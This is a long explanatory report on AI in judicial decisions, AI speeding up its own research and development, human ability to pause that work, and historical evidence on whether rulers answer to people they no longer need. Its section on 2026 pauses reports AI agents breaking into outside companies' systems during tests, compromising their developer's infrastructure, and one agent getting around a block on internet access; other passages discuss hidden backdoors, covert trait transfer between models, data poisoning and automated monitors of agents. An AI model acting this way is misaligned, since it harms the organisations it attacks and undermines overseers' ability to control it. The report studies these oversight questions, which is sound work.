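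*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, describes the researchers' attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

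In their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a more everyday problem that 61 federal judges had already faced. Two people from the same state have a car accident in another state, and a court in a third state has to decide whose law applies. Wyoming has a firm rule that applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard that applies the law of the state most closely connected to the dispute. The experiment took this to be the state where both people lived. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports how often each decision-maker chose the legally correct answer.

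| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges' very low score needs careful interpretation because the experiment counts every departure from the expected answer as an error, although South Dakota's standard gives judges room to disagree. A federal judge would also normally ask a clerk to research a question like this, and GPT-5's training data may have included the original study. Still, judges made mistakes even under Wyoming's firm rule, and GPT-5 made none. This is good evidence that recent models can apply a clear rule to agreed facts, but much weaker evidence about trials, where the hard part is often deciding which witness to believe.

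In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the law against what seemed just in the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking the models to predict what a judge would do made them a little less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

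This may not count against the models, since a tenant may prefer a judge who follows the rule to one who likes her landlord. Posner thinks flexibility is part of what makes experienced judges good, and in an April 2026 lecture he asked whether anyone would want law students to be judges. That is a good question about hard cases, but a law student might be able to handle a parking fine.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and suggests the models may therefore be more accurate. But a program that always gave the average sentence would score perfectly on this test, even if the average was much too harsh. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) describes a study of a more basic legal skill, judging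 what a reasonable person would think or do. Chatbots did well in some areas but showed "worrisome trends" in others.

The closest thing to Volokh's blind test of judicial opinions is a study from teaching. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) reports that 16 American law professors rated AI answers to contract law questions above their colleagues' answers, without knowing who had written each one. The answers were short and meant for students, so no one stood to lose property or liberty because of them.

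### Deciding what the law should mean

In 2024, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Their answers didn't decide the case, but Newsom suggested that judges might use such models to find the ordinary meaning of words. Kieffaber calls this the law's equivalent of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion. The idea is attractive because a model has learned from a vast amount of ordinary writing, so its answer might depend less on a judge's own preferences.

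*Against AI Jurisprudence*, by Pruss and Allen, calls this a false promise. The wording of a question can change a model's answer. The law professor Jonathan Choi put five legal questions to ChatGPT, each in 2,000 phrasings, and got varying answers. A judge who asks only once may therefore influence the answer without knowing it. Outsiders could also tamper with a model's training data. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes a panel at which one speaker cited research by Google scientists in which spending as little as $60 on expired web domains could plant a false fact in that data.

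Better models may be more consistent, and developers can filter their data, but several answers can still fit the existing cases equally well. Caputo describes how a judge then chooses by considering justice, policy or principle. A language model also needs something beyond past text to make that choice, and its developers supply much of it by training the model to follow certain values.

Some lawyers see a contract as a promise that it is wrong to break, while others see it as a choice between doing what one agreed to do and paying compensation. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, argues that choosing a language model has become an exercise of legal judgment because models differ on such questions. He works for a company that sells legal AI, but his argument does little to promote it. If courts relied on these models, a justice ministry that switched suppliers to save money could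 change contract law without parliament's approval.

Posner would keep people in charge of close cases. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### Whether people think a machine hearing is fair

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people read about legal proceedings and rated their fairness. The researchers varied whether a human or an AI system decided, whether the person affected got a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision. Participants generally thought the human proceedings were fairer. But a hearing and an understandable decision narrowed the gap, and in some circumstances participants rated the machine court as no less fair than a human one. Their preference for human judges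 seemed to come mostly from a belief that humans were more accurate and thorough, so it might weaken if machines became better at the job.

Later experiments suggest that people prefer a mixture of human and AI judging. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) tested 264 people online and concluded that full automation makes decisions seem less fair, while combining AI with a human judge may preserve trust. Preferences also depend on the kind of dispute. Watamura asked people in Japan about 46 kinds, in two studies with 1,384 and 596 participants. They strongly preferred humans for disputes about personal relationships, which they distinguished from more procedural disputes with institutions.

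All these people judged imaginary cases, and someone who has just lost custody of her children may react differently. If hearings make machine courts seem fairer, the ratings could also mislead a government into adding hearings that never change the result.

### What courts and arbitrators use in late 2026

In 2022, the Estonian justice ministry denied that the country had built a robot judge for claims below €7,000, stating that there had never been such a project or even an ambition to start one. The ministry was looking for ways to automate procedural steps. The robot judge story comes from a 2019 magazine article and has been repeated for years. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French article about the GPT-5 experiment, still repeats it.

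China uses AI much more widely in its courts. A court in Shenzhen introduced a language model in 2024 to help with work from registering cases to drafting judgments. The Supreme People's Court told judges in 2022 that AI may assist them but may not decide cases, and that they remain responsible for their rulings. Yet some courts have used software that compares a draft judgment with similar past cases and alerts the judge's superiors if the draft differs too much. This gives judges the same incentive to agree with the software that benefits assessors have when they must explain every disagreement.

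Official reports list hundreds of AI tools in European justice systems, Glavina writes in *How Much AI in Courts is Too Much?* American judges often choose their own tools. Surveys that Posner cited suggest that a majority of federal judges use AI in some way, and *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* points out that a judge may have no duty to disclose it. In *Judges On AI*, the federal judge Alan Albright says AI could help judges organise documents and prepare for hearings, which would leave them more time for the issues in dispute.

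In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) examine a more ambitious arrangement in which a model helps write the judgment while the judge keeps ultimate control. In practice, that control can be weak. In 2025, two federal judges, one in New Jersey and one in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled orders issued under their names and later explained that their staff had used chatbots to prepare them. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) proposes that the judiciary run its own secure system for testing the leading models, which would at least help judges learn where the models fail.

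The closest thing to a working robot judge is an AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, introduced in November 2025. It handles construction disputes argued entirely in writing, and both sides have to agree to use it. The system summarises their claims, lets them correct the summary and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and signs. The association promises faster and cheaper decisions, and Posner thinks that AI might become established in private arbitration before it does in courts.

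Arbitration is a good place to try AI judges because two building firms can decide that a quick ruling matters more than a human one. A defendant in a state court hasn't agreed to anything, yet if she ignores the claim, the court can rule against her and have her car seized. Some arbitration is hardly voluntary either, since employers and phone companies often require it in contracts that few people read. American courts can overturn an arbitrator's decision only on narrow grounds, which usually don't include getting the law wrong. If every phone contract required AI arbitration, millions of people would have technically consented to be judged by a machine, with very little right of appeal.

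### What the law allows

The EU's AI Act treats software as high-risk if it helps judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The same goes for similar uses in arbitration, but not for purely administrative tasks such as removing names from judgments. The Act's preamble states that humans must make the final decision, but a preamble isn't binding by itself, and no article expressly bans an AI judge. The duties for these high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

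In ruling T-323 in 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT. The judge, Juan Manuel Padilla, had asked it whether an autistic boy's insurer should waive charges for his therapy, and included the answers in his judgment. The court found that he had not denied anyone a fair trial, because he had reached his decision before consulting the chatbot. It ruled that AI can't replace a judge's own reasoning, and that judges who use it must say so and check what it tells them. The judiciary's governing body then issued guidelines. Deciding before consulting AI is a sensible safeguard, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a judge did so.

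### Who would change the law

Until 1991, English courts held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. The rule went back to a book published in 1736. The House of Lords, then the highest court, abandoned it because marriage and the position of women had changed so much. A judge who always followed settled law would have let the husband in the 1991 case go free.

Textualists might answer that parliaments should make such changes, since voters can remove legislators but not judges. On this view, a rigid machine judge would strengthen democracy. The argument is serious, but legislatures can leave a bad rule in place for decades, especially if it affects people with few votes.

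Engineers could tell a machine to depart from precedent when justice required it, but Katz and Zamir's results suggest that present models would do this badly. Even with better models, whoever wrote that instruction would decide how readily every court in the country should depart from precedent.

The law also develops through disagreement. The US Supreme Court often takes a case because appeals courts have reached different answers, which gives it competing arguments to compare. Katz and Zamir found far less variation among models' answers than among people's. They think consistency is usually a virtue, but they also discuss its drawbacks. If every lower court used the same model, the courts would agree even when the model was wrong, and the higher court might never hear the better argument.

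### Who could refuse to apply an unjust law

In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty. Juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings, even when they were worth more. A machine with good price data would have valued them correctly, so more people would have hanged.

Human judges have a poor record of refusing to apply unjust laws. Robert Cover's *Justice Accused* (1975) describes American judges who hated slavery and still sent escaped slaves back to their owners. Discretion can also protect the guilty, as when an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted the killers of Emmett Till, a black teenager, in 1955. So human discretion isn't a reliable defence against injustice. But some people do refuse, and as with soldiers, a government can't be sure in advance how many will. With machine judges, it could test whether the software would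 apply an unjust law before passing it.

### Whether a person could still argue a case

In July 2025, the lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude the documents from a case he had argued before the US Supreme Court and had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. Claude sometimes missed the point of a question, but he concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. This could greatly help people who can't afford a lawyer, but it could also mislead them, since chatbots have invented cases that were then cited in court filings.

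The advantage is less certain once the judge is a machine too. A company with access to the same model could test 1,000 versions of its argument and file the one that won most often, while a tenant who wrote her own letter would have one attempt. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) raises the problem that parties who understand AI could gain an unfair advantage over those who don't, and names appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard.

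Courts could reduce the gap by letting everyone test arguments on the model for free, but then nobody could sensibly go to court without using it. A tenant who wanted to explain the marks on her floor in her own words would still need a person to hear her. Most judges now learn to question witnesses by running trials, so if human judges heard only appeals, they would need another way to learn.

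## AI and robot development: can people still stop and correct it?

Benefits offices, armies and courts get most of their advanced AI from a handful of companies. A minister who dislikes one system can order another, but that helps little if both inherited the same fault.

The programmer Ken Thompson explained in 1984 how such a fault can stay hidden. A compiler is a program that turns readable code into instructions a computer can run, and programmers use old compilers to build new ones. Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a back door to one program and added the same trick to every new version of itself. Its maker could then delete the trick from the compiler's readable code, and anyone who checked that code would find nothing wrong.

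AI systems can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. This worked only when both models had started from the same or a very similar base, which limits the result, but companies train new models partly on the output of old ones. People who understand the development work can at least look for faults like these, but if they stop understanding it, they have to trust one machine to check another.

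### How much of the research AI does

Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes a measure Anthropic published in September 2026 of how independently AI works on the company's AI research and development. Its scale, devised by Epoch, runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, but no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

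"Leads" is slightly misleading, because an AI can do most of the work on a project that someone else decided to pursue. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, which is a questionable way to measure how well people can do without those models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to pause. It hopes to have an automated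 researcher by March 2028.

According to the same account, some teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Fewer people came in 2026 because coding agents could fix the problem, and one team stopped holding the sessions. That saves everyone time, but the sessions also helped people learn how the infrastructure worked, and people might understand it less well without them.

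### The first outside estimate

Both companies produced those figures themselves. In November, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, published an outside check of one of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

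The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main figure, from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model, did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

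Until then, the published evidence had pointed to a smaller speed-up from AI. Anthropic's public risk report in August put it at less than a factor of two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and described a figure above two as plausible. Anthropic's later documents gave at least 1.5 and then about 1.7, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 figure because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

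The case against a doubling has become weaker, but nobody has established that there was one. Lorica notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. And AI improves most easily on tasks with checkable answers.

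Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it would apply to almost any evidence about what causes a speed-up.

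### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks its conclusion implies something more dramatic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. She treats a model's capability as training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods for using it, M. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

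g = g(M) + g(C)

If methods and compute used to contribute equally to growth, methods have to improve three times as fast for g to double while compute grows at its old rate. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, and Cotra estimates a factor of about ten.

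In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Cotra's calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counted for a third instead of half, the same tripling would take 27 times as much labour. Anyone who found that absurd would have to doubt either Cotra's model or the doubling.

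Cotra points out that if every improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. But if new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, each round of improvement adds less than the one before. A year of faster progress isn't enough to tell which is happening, especially when the evidence about bottlenecks is secret.

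### People as the slow step

Human control has a practical problem even if the loop fades. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people's review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, an example of a rule that engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does a fraction p of the work k times faster, the whole job goes faster by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose writing code takes 80% of a project's time and human review takes 20%. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 3.6 times faster, and review takes up 71% of the remaining time. A manager under pressure would then look to cut review time, for much the same reason that an army in a hurry looks to cut the officer's ten-minute check.

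Software already does most of the checking on Anthropic's agents. Raj reports that about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any moment in August. An automated monitor examined every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. The company's systems also flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The people reading them can't tell from those 50 alone whether the software picked the right ones. To find out, they would have to read some of the others or insert known errors and see whether the software catches them.

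Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general worry as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

They admit that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap doesn't prove control has failed, since safeguards may be stronger than they currently need to be. It is more useful to ask whether people can act before a problem grows beyond their control.

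The record on timing is poor so far. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company's August report that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the July date. If the pace of progress really has doubled, that was enough time for about seven months of progress at the old pace.

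### Robots that build robots

Robots spread more slowly than software because they have to be built. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that this would slow the growth of robot production less than one might expect. AI would first direct human workers, making them much more productive. Robots would then replace the workers, including those who build robots, and factories could produce the machinery for more factories. They estimate that such a system could copy itself about once a year, even with today's physical technology.

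The time it takes the stock of robots to double is what matters. If a set of machines can make new machines worth a fraction b of its own value each year, and a fraction d wears out, the doubling time in years is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + b − d)

If b is 1.1 and d is 0.1, the stock doubles every year. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. If that number doubled every year, it would reach about 150 million in five years and nearly five billion in ten. The stock actually grew by about 9% in 2024, and at that rate it would take eight years to double.

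A shortage of one essential part can hold back robot production. If robot makers could increase their supply of precision gears by only 20% a year, the stock of robots would take nearly four years to double, however fast they made the arms. Robots also need strong magnets, most of which come from China. In April 2025, Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls on magnets had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot. New mines often take more than a decade to open. Energy is perhaps a less severe limit. A solar panel typically generates the energy used to make it within a year or so, though connecting it to a grid can take much longer.

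A country in a hurry could convert its existing industry, as the United States did in 1942 when it stopped making private cars and switched the factories to weapons. That could produce a large early jump in production, but it wouldn't supply new gears and magnets year after year.

Trammell and Patel argue that if people were no longer a bottleneck, the economy would already amount to a network of self-replicating robot factories, even if no single factory could copy itself on site. Each advance in technology could then permanently raise the growth rate. But the most advanced economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries, which is good evidence that production still needs people. It doesn't rule out a change once robots become capable enough.

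### What robot factories do now

Robots have built robots since at least 2001, when the Japanese company Fanuc began making robots this way at one of its factories. Journalists reported soon afterwards that the factory made about 50 robots a day and ran for up to 30 days without supervision. Fanuc still employs thousands of people to design the robots, repair the machines and deal with customers, and other companies supply many of the parts.

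In 2025 the American company Figure announced a production line that could make up to 12,000 humanoid robots a year, and said its robots would help build others. Actual output may be lower, and helping on a production line is far from running one. Even South Korea, which uses more robots for its size than any other country, had about ten manufacturing workers for every industrial robot in 2023.

For now, hardware is much easier to stop than software. A factory needs land, electricity, suppliers and staff, so a government can find it and shut it down, and its workers can strike. A company, however, can start another training run in an existing building without the neighbours noticing. Hardware would become harder to stop if robots took over the supply chain, because there would be no miners or gear-makers to go on strike.

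### Who stopped the work in 2026

People stopped AI development several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that the agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

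This was a real use of human control, and the machines did not prevent it. But the people in charge stopped their agents a week after the damage was done. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on the 16th.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

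OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got around a block on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the company stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It set no date for resuming, but said it would first have to be confident in additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

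In each case somebody had noticed the machines misbehaving, so the pauses are weaker evidence that people would stop work that seemed to be going well. A fault like Thompson's gives nobody a reason to stop. The pauses also show that a few executives have control, while a claimant whose benefits office uses the model has no say in whether training resumes.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for regulation and a wider slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely, while President Trump rejected new rules.

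### Whether rivals would make pauses harder

Anthropic has argued that if one company stopped alone, it would only change who was in the lead. According to The Next Web, it proposes a way for leading laboratories in several countries to slow down together and verify that the others have done so. Anthropic has a strong interest in staying ahead, which gives it a reason to make this argument, but the arithmetic supports it. A developer two months ahead of its nearest rival loses a quarter of that lead in a two-week pause and all of it in a two-month one. If everyone's progress doubles in speed, a pause of the same length loses twice as much progress.

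The short pauses of 2026 are little evidence of whether a company would accept a long one. They followed embarrassing incidents, which gave even a self-interested company good reasons to stop for a while. Embarrassment would not be enough to bring about a year-long pause, which would probably require a law or an agreement that also bound competitors.

Such an agreement would have to cover more than one model. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August because of its possible hacking abilities, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week. OpenAI reports that its researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. An inspector counting the chips in use would have seen almost no pause, and would have needed to know what each chip was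 training to detect it.

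## Would a state that does not need its people still answer to them?

A law to pause AI development would need a government that still listens to its voters. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to listen less once machines replace citizens as a source of tax revenue, force and legal judgment. Anyone planning an AI-enabled coup would be counting on the same replacement. Both worries assume that rulers serve their people largely because they need them. Nobody can test this on a machine government, but researchers can compare countries and periods in which rulers needed their people to different degrees.

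### Need and fear

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how a ruler's need for his subjects can restrain him in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European kings fought constantly and couldn't pay for their wars from their own estates, so they had to get money from merchants and landowners. In return, some kings accepted parliaments and limits on their power. Wiens, Poast and Clark explain in *The Political Resource Curse* that a promise of good behaviour wasn't enough, because people who can move a business abroad or hide their income will cooperate only if they believe the ruler won't cheat them later. He therefore needs institutions that let them hold him to his word.

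The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put more weight on the elite's fear of revolt. In their *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), a rich elite faces a poor majority that might rise up. The elite can offer to share its wealth, but everyone knows it may stop sharing once the threat has passed. Giving poor people the vote makes the offer believable, because they can then enforce it even when they are not threatening to revolt. As Trammell and Patel summarise the argument, industrialisation spread democracy by giving economic power to a mass of workers who could easily organise.

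Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in his 2021 essay "Is Democracy a Fad?" that democracy may not last. Democracies have been rare for most of history, and if industrial conditions produced the present ones, automation could end those conditions and the democracies with them.

*When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, a more recent essay, reduces this way of thinking to a formula:

Power ⇔ (Violence or Work) and Coordination

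A group has a say if its members can act together and can either fight or withhold vital work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too poor and scattered to use that power. Podcasters could quickly organise a strike, but it would have no effect because their work isn't vital.

The formula leaves out priests, as the essay admits, and it is hard to test. Rich countries have moved most of their workers into services without becoming less democratic. The essay replies that lorry drivers and dockers can still bring a country to a halt, which protects everyone else. If so, democracy would show no decline until machines replaced the last vital workers, and the lack of decline today is not evidence for or against the formula. The essay concedes that this answer is unsatisfying.

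### What oil money does to governments

Oil is a better test because it can bring a government a lot of money while employing few people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring how democratic each was from 0 to 10. He took account of income, religion, membership of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and how democratic the state had been five years earlier. When oil exports rose by one standard deviation as a share of the economy, the score fell by 0.49 points over five years. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points.

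Some of Ross's other results fit the idea that states answer to people they need. Exports of food and other crops, which take far more workers to produce, did not harm democracy. Governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes tended to be more democratic, although this effect disappeared within two or three years. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have more soldiers. Ross also cites a sceptic, John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but little demand for democracy.

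Countries with oil may have been different before they found it, which weakens this kind of comparison. Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy when prospectors found oil there in 1938. Researchers can address this problem by comparing each country with its own past. When Ross did so, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he reports in a footnote.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) made this objection with much more data. They followed countries from as early as 1800 to 2006, compared each with its own past, and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to prevent democracy. Of 53 states that relied on natural resources, they counted only eight that resource wealth might have harmed.

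Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, so the data from more than half of those two centuries could not show oil's effects. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers and five times the rate of the larger producers. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo said, but other countries moved much further towards democracy in the same years.

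The reply is convincing, partly because it explains why the effect appeared when it did. Oil made little difference until rulers could spend the proceeds. The same would presumably be true of AI, so a government whose AI companies kept their profits abroad would not gain an oil state's independence from its people. Rich democracies are far from that independence now. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67% of government revenue in the United States and 46% in Britain in 2024.

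If oil money frees rulers from their people, losing it should make them more accountable. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores followed the average for the group. Ten years after it, 33 of the 36 had become more democratic. After 15 years, the countries' scores had risen by about nine percentage points relative to the trend, and by about 13 in countries whose production peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, and protests and competitive elections became more common.

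This is probably the best evidence that a state's need for its people matters, since the timing of a peak depends heavily on geology and is hard to predict. Some other cause could have coincided with the peaks, but it would have to have done so in many countries at different times. The effect is moderate. These states remained much less democratic than countries without oil, so most of their rulers evidently found other ways to stay in power.

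### Whether the windfall or democracy came first

Most of this research concerns dictatorships that failed to become democratic, whereas citizens of a democracy worry about losing the democracy they have. Wiens, Poast and Clark studied both problems using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Greater dependence on natural resources made an autocracy less likely to become a democracy, but had no appreciable effect on whether a democracy survived. Bergougui and Murshed (2020), who studied 100 developing countries, likewise saw signs of an oil curse when they left earlier democratic institutions out of the analysis.

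Individual countries fit this only roughly. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies despite their oil. Guyana began producing oil in 2019, and Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that the discovery has not fundamentally changed its politics. That is encouraging, but a government may take more than a few years to realize that it can do without taxpayers.

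Norway is the usual example of a democracy that survived a windfall. All men could vote by 1898 and all women by 1913, decades before oil companies made the first big discovery in 1969. By then, Norwegians also had parties, courts and newspapers that could watch what the government did with the money. But the state still needed its people after the oil arrived. In 1995, fuel exports came to about 13% of Norway's economy, compared with 46% of Kuwait's. Norwegians still pay high taxes, and the army still conscripts them, including women since 2015. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can handle a large oil income, but weaker evidence about a democracy with no other income.

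### Living well without a say

The Gulf monarchies come closer to not needing their citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* uses Saudi Arabia and Oman as warnings, but its claim that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty" is wrong and makes the comparison less useful. Ross describes the Arab oil states as high-income countries, and citizens of the richest ones typically pay no tax on their salaries and can often get a government job.

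Saudis and Kuwaitis have little say in how they are governed. Kapitál's *Blood Oil* describes Saudi Arabia as an absolute monarchy that makes opposition effectively impossible. Kuwait had the region's strongest elected parliament until May 2024, when the emir suspended it for up to four years. Kuwaitis who disliked this still had their houses and salaries, much like the woman who receives a generous public dividend but has no say in whether her country goes to war.

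So relative disempowerment without poverty is possible. But these rulers may not be generous out of kindness. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. He didn't need his subjects' taxes, but he had reason to fear them. A ruler with an automated army would have less reason to fear his subjects.

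Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and they do most of the work. These states need foreigners' labour far more than their citizens', yet foreigners can't vote, and an employer can replace a worker who complains. Being needed as a group gives people little leverage if each of them is easy to replace and they can't organise. This is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, and it means people could lose leverage well before machines do all the work. For example, a tax inspector whom software could replace next month is already in a weak position to refuse an order.

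### Conscription and the vote

Armies are another test, because governments have needed large numbers of soldiers in some periods and not in others. Swedish campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote". Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901 and gave men the vote in 1909. In 1918, after four years of war, Britain extended the vote from about 60% of men to nearly all men, and to many women over 30. It also lowered the voting age for men who had served and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years.

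Other countries raised armies without extending the vote. Prussia had conscription from 1814 but gave the votes of the rich far more weight in elections to its own parliament until 1918. Japan began conscription in 1873 but did not let all adult men vote until 1925. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet Southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until the 1960s. New Zealand, by contrast, gave women the vote in 1893 without wanting them as soldiers. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), a worldwide history of voting rights, the political scientist Adam Przeworski concluded that poorer men mostly won the vote because elites feared revolution, while parties extended it to women to win elections.

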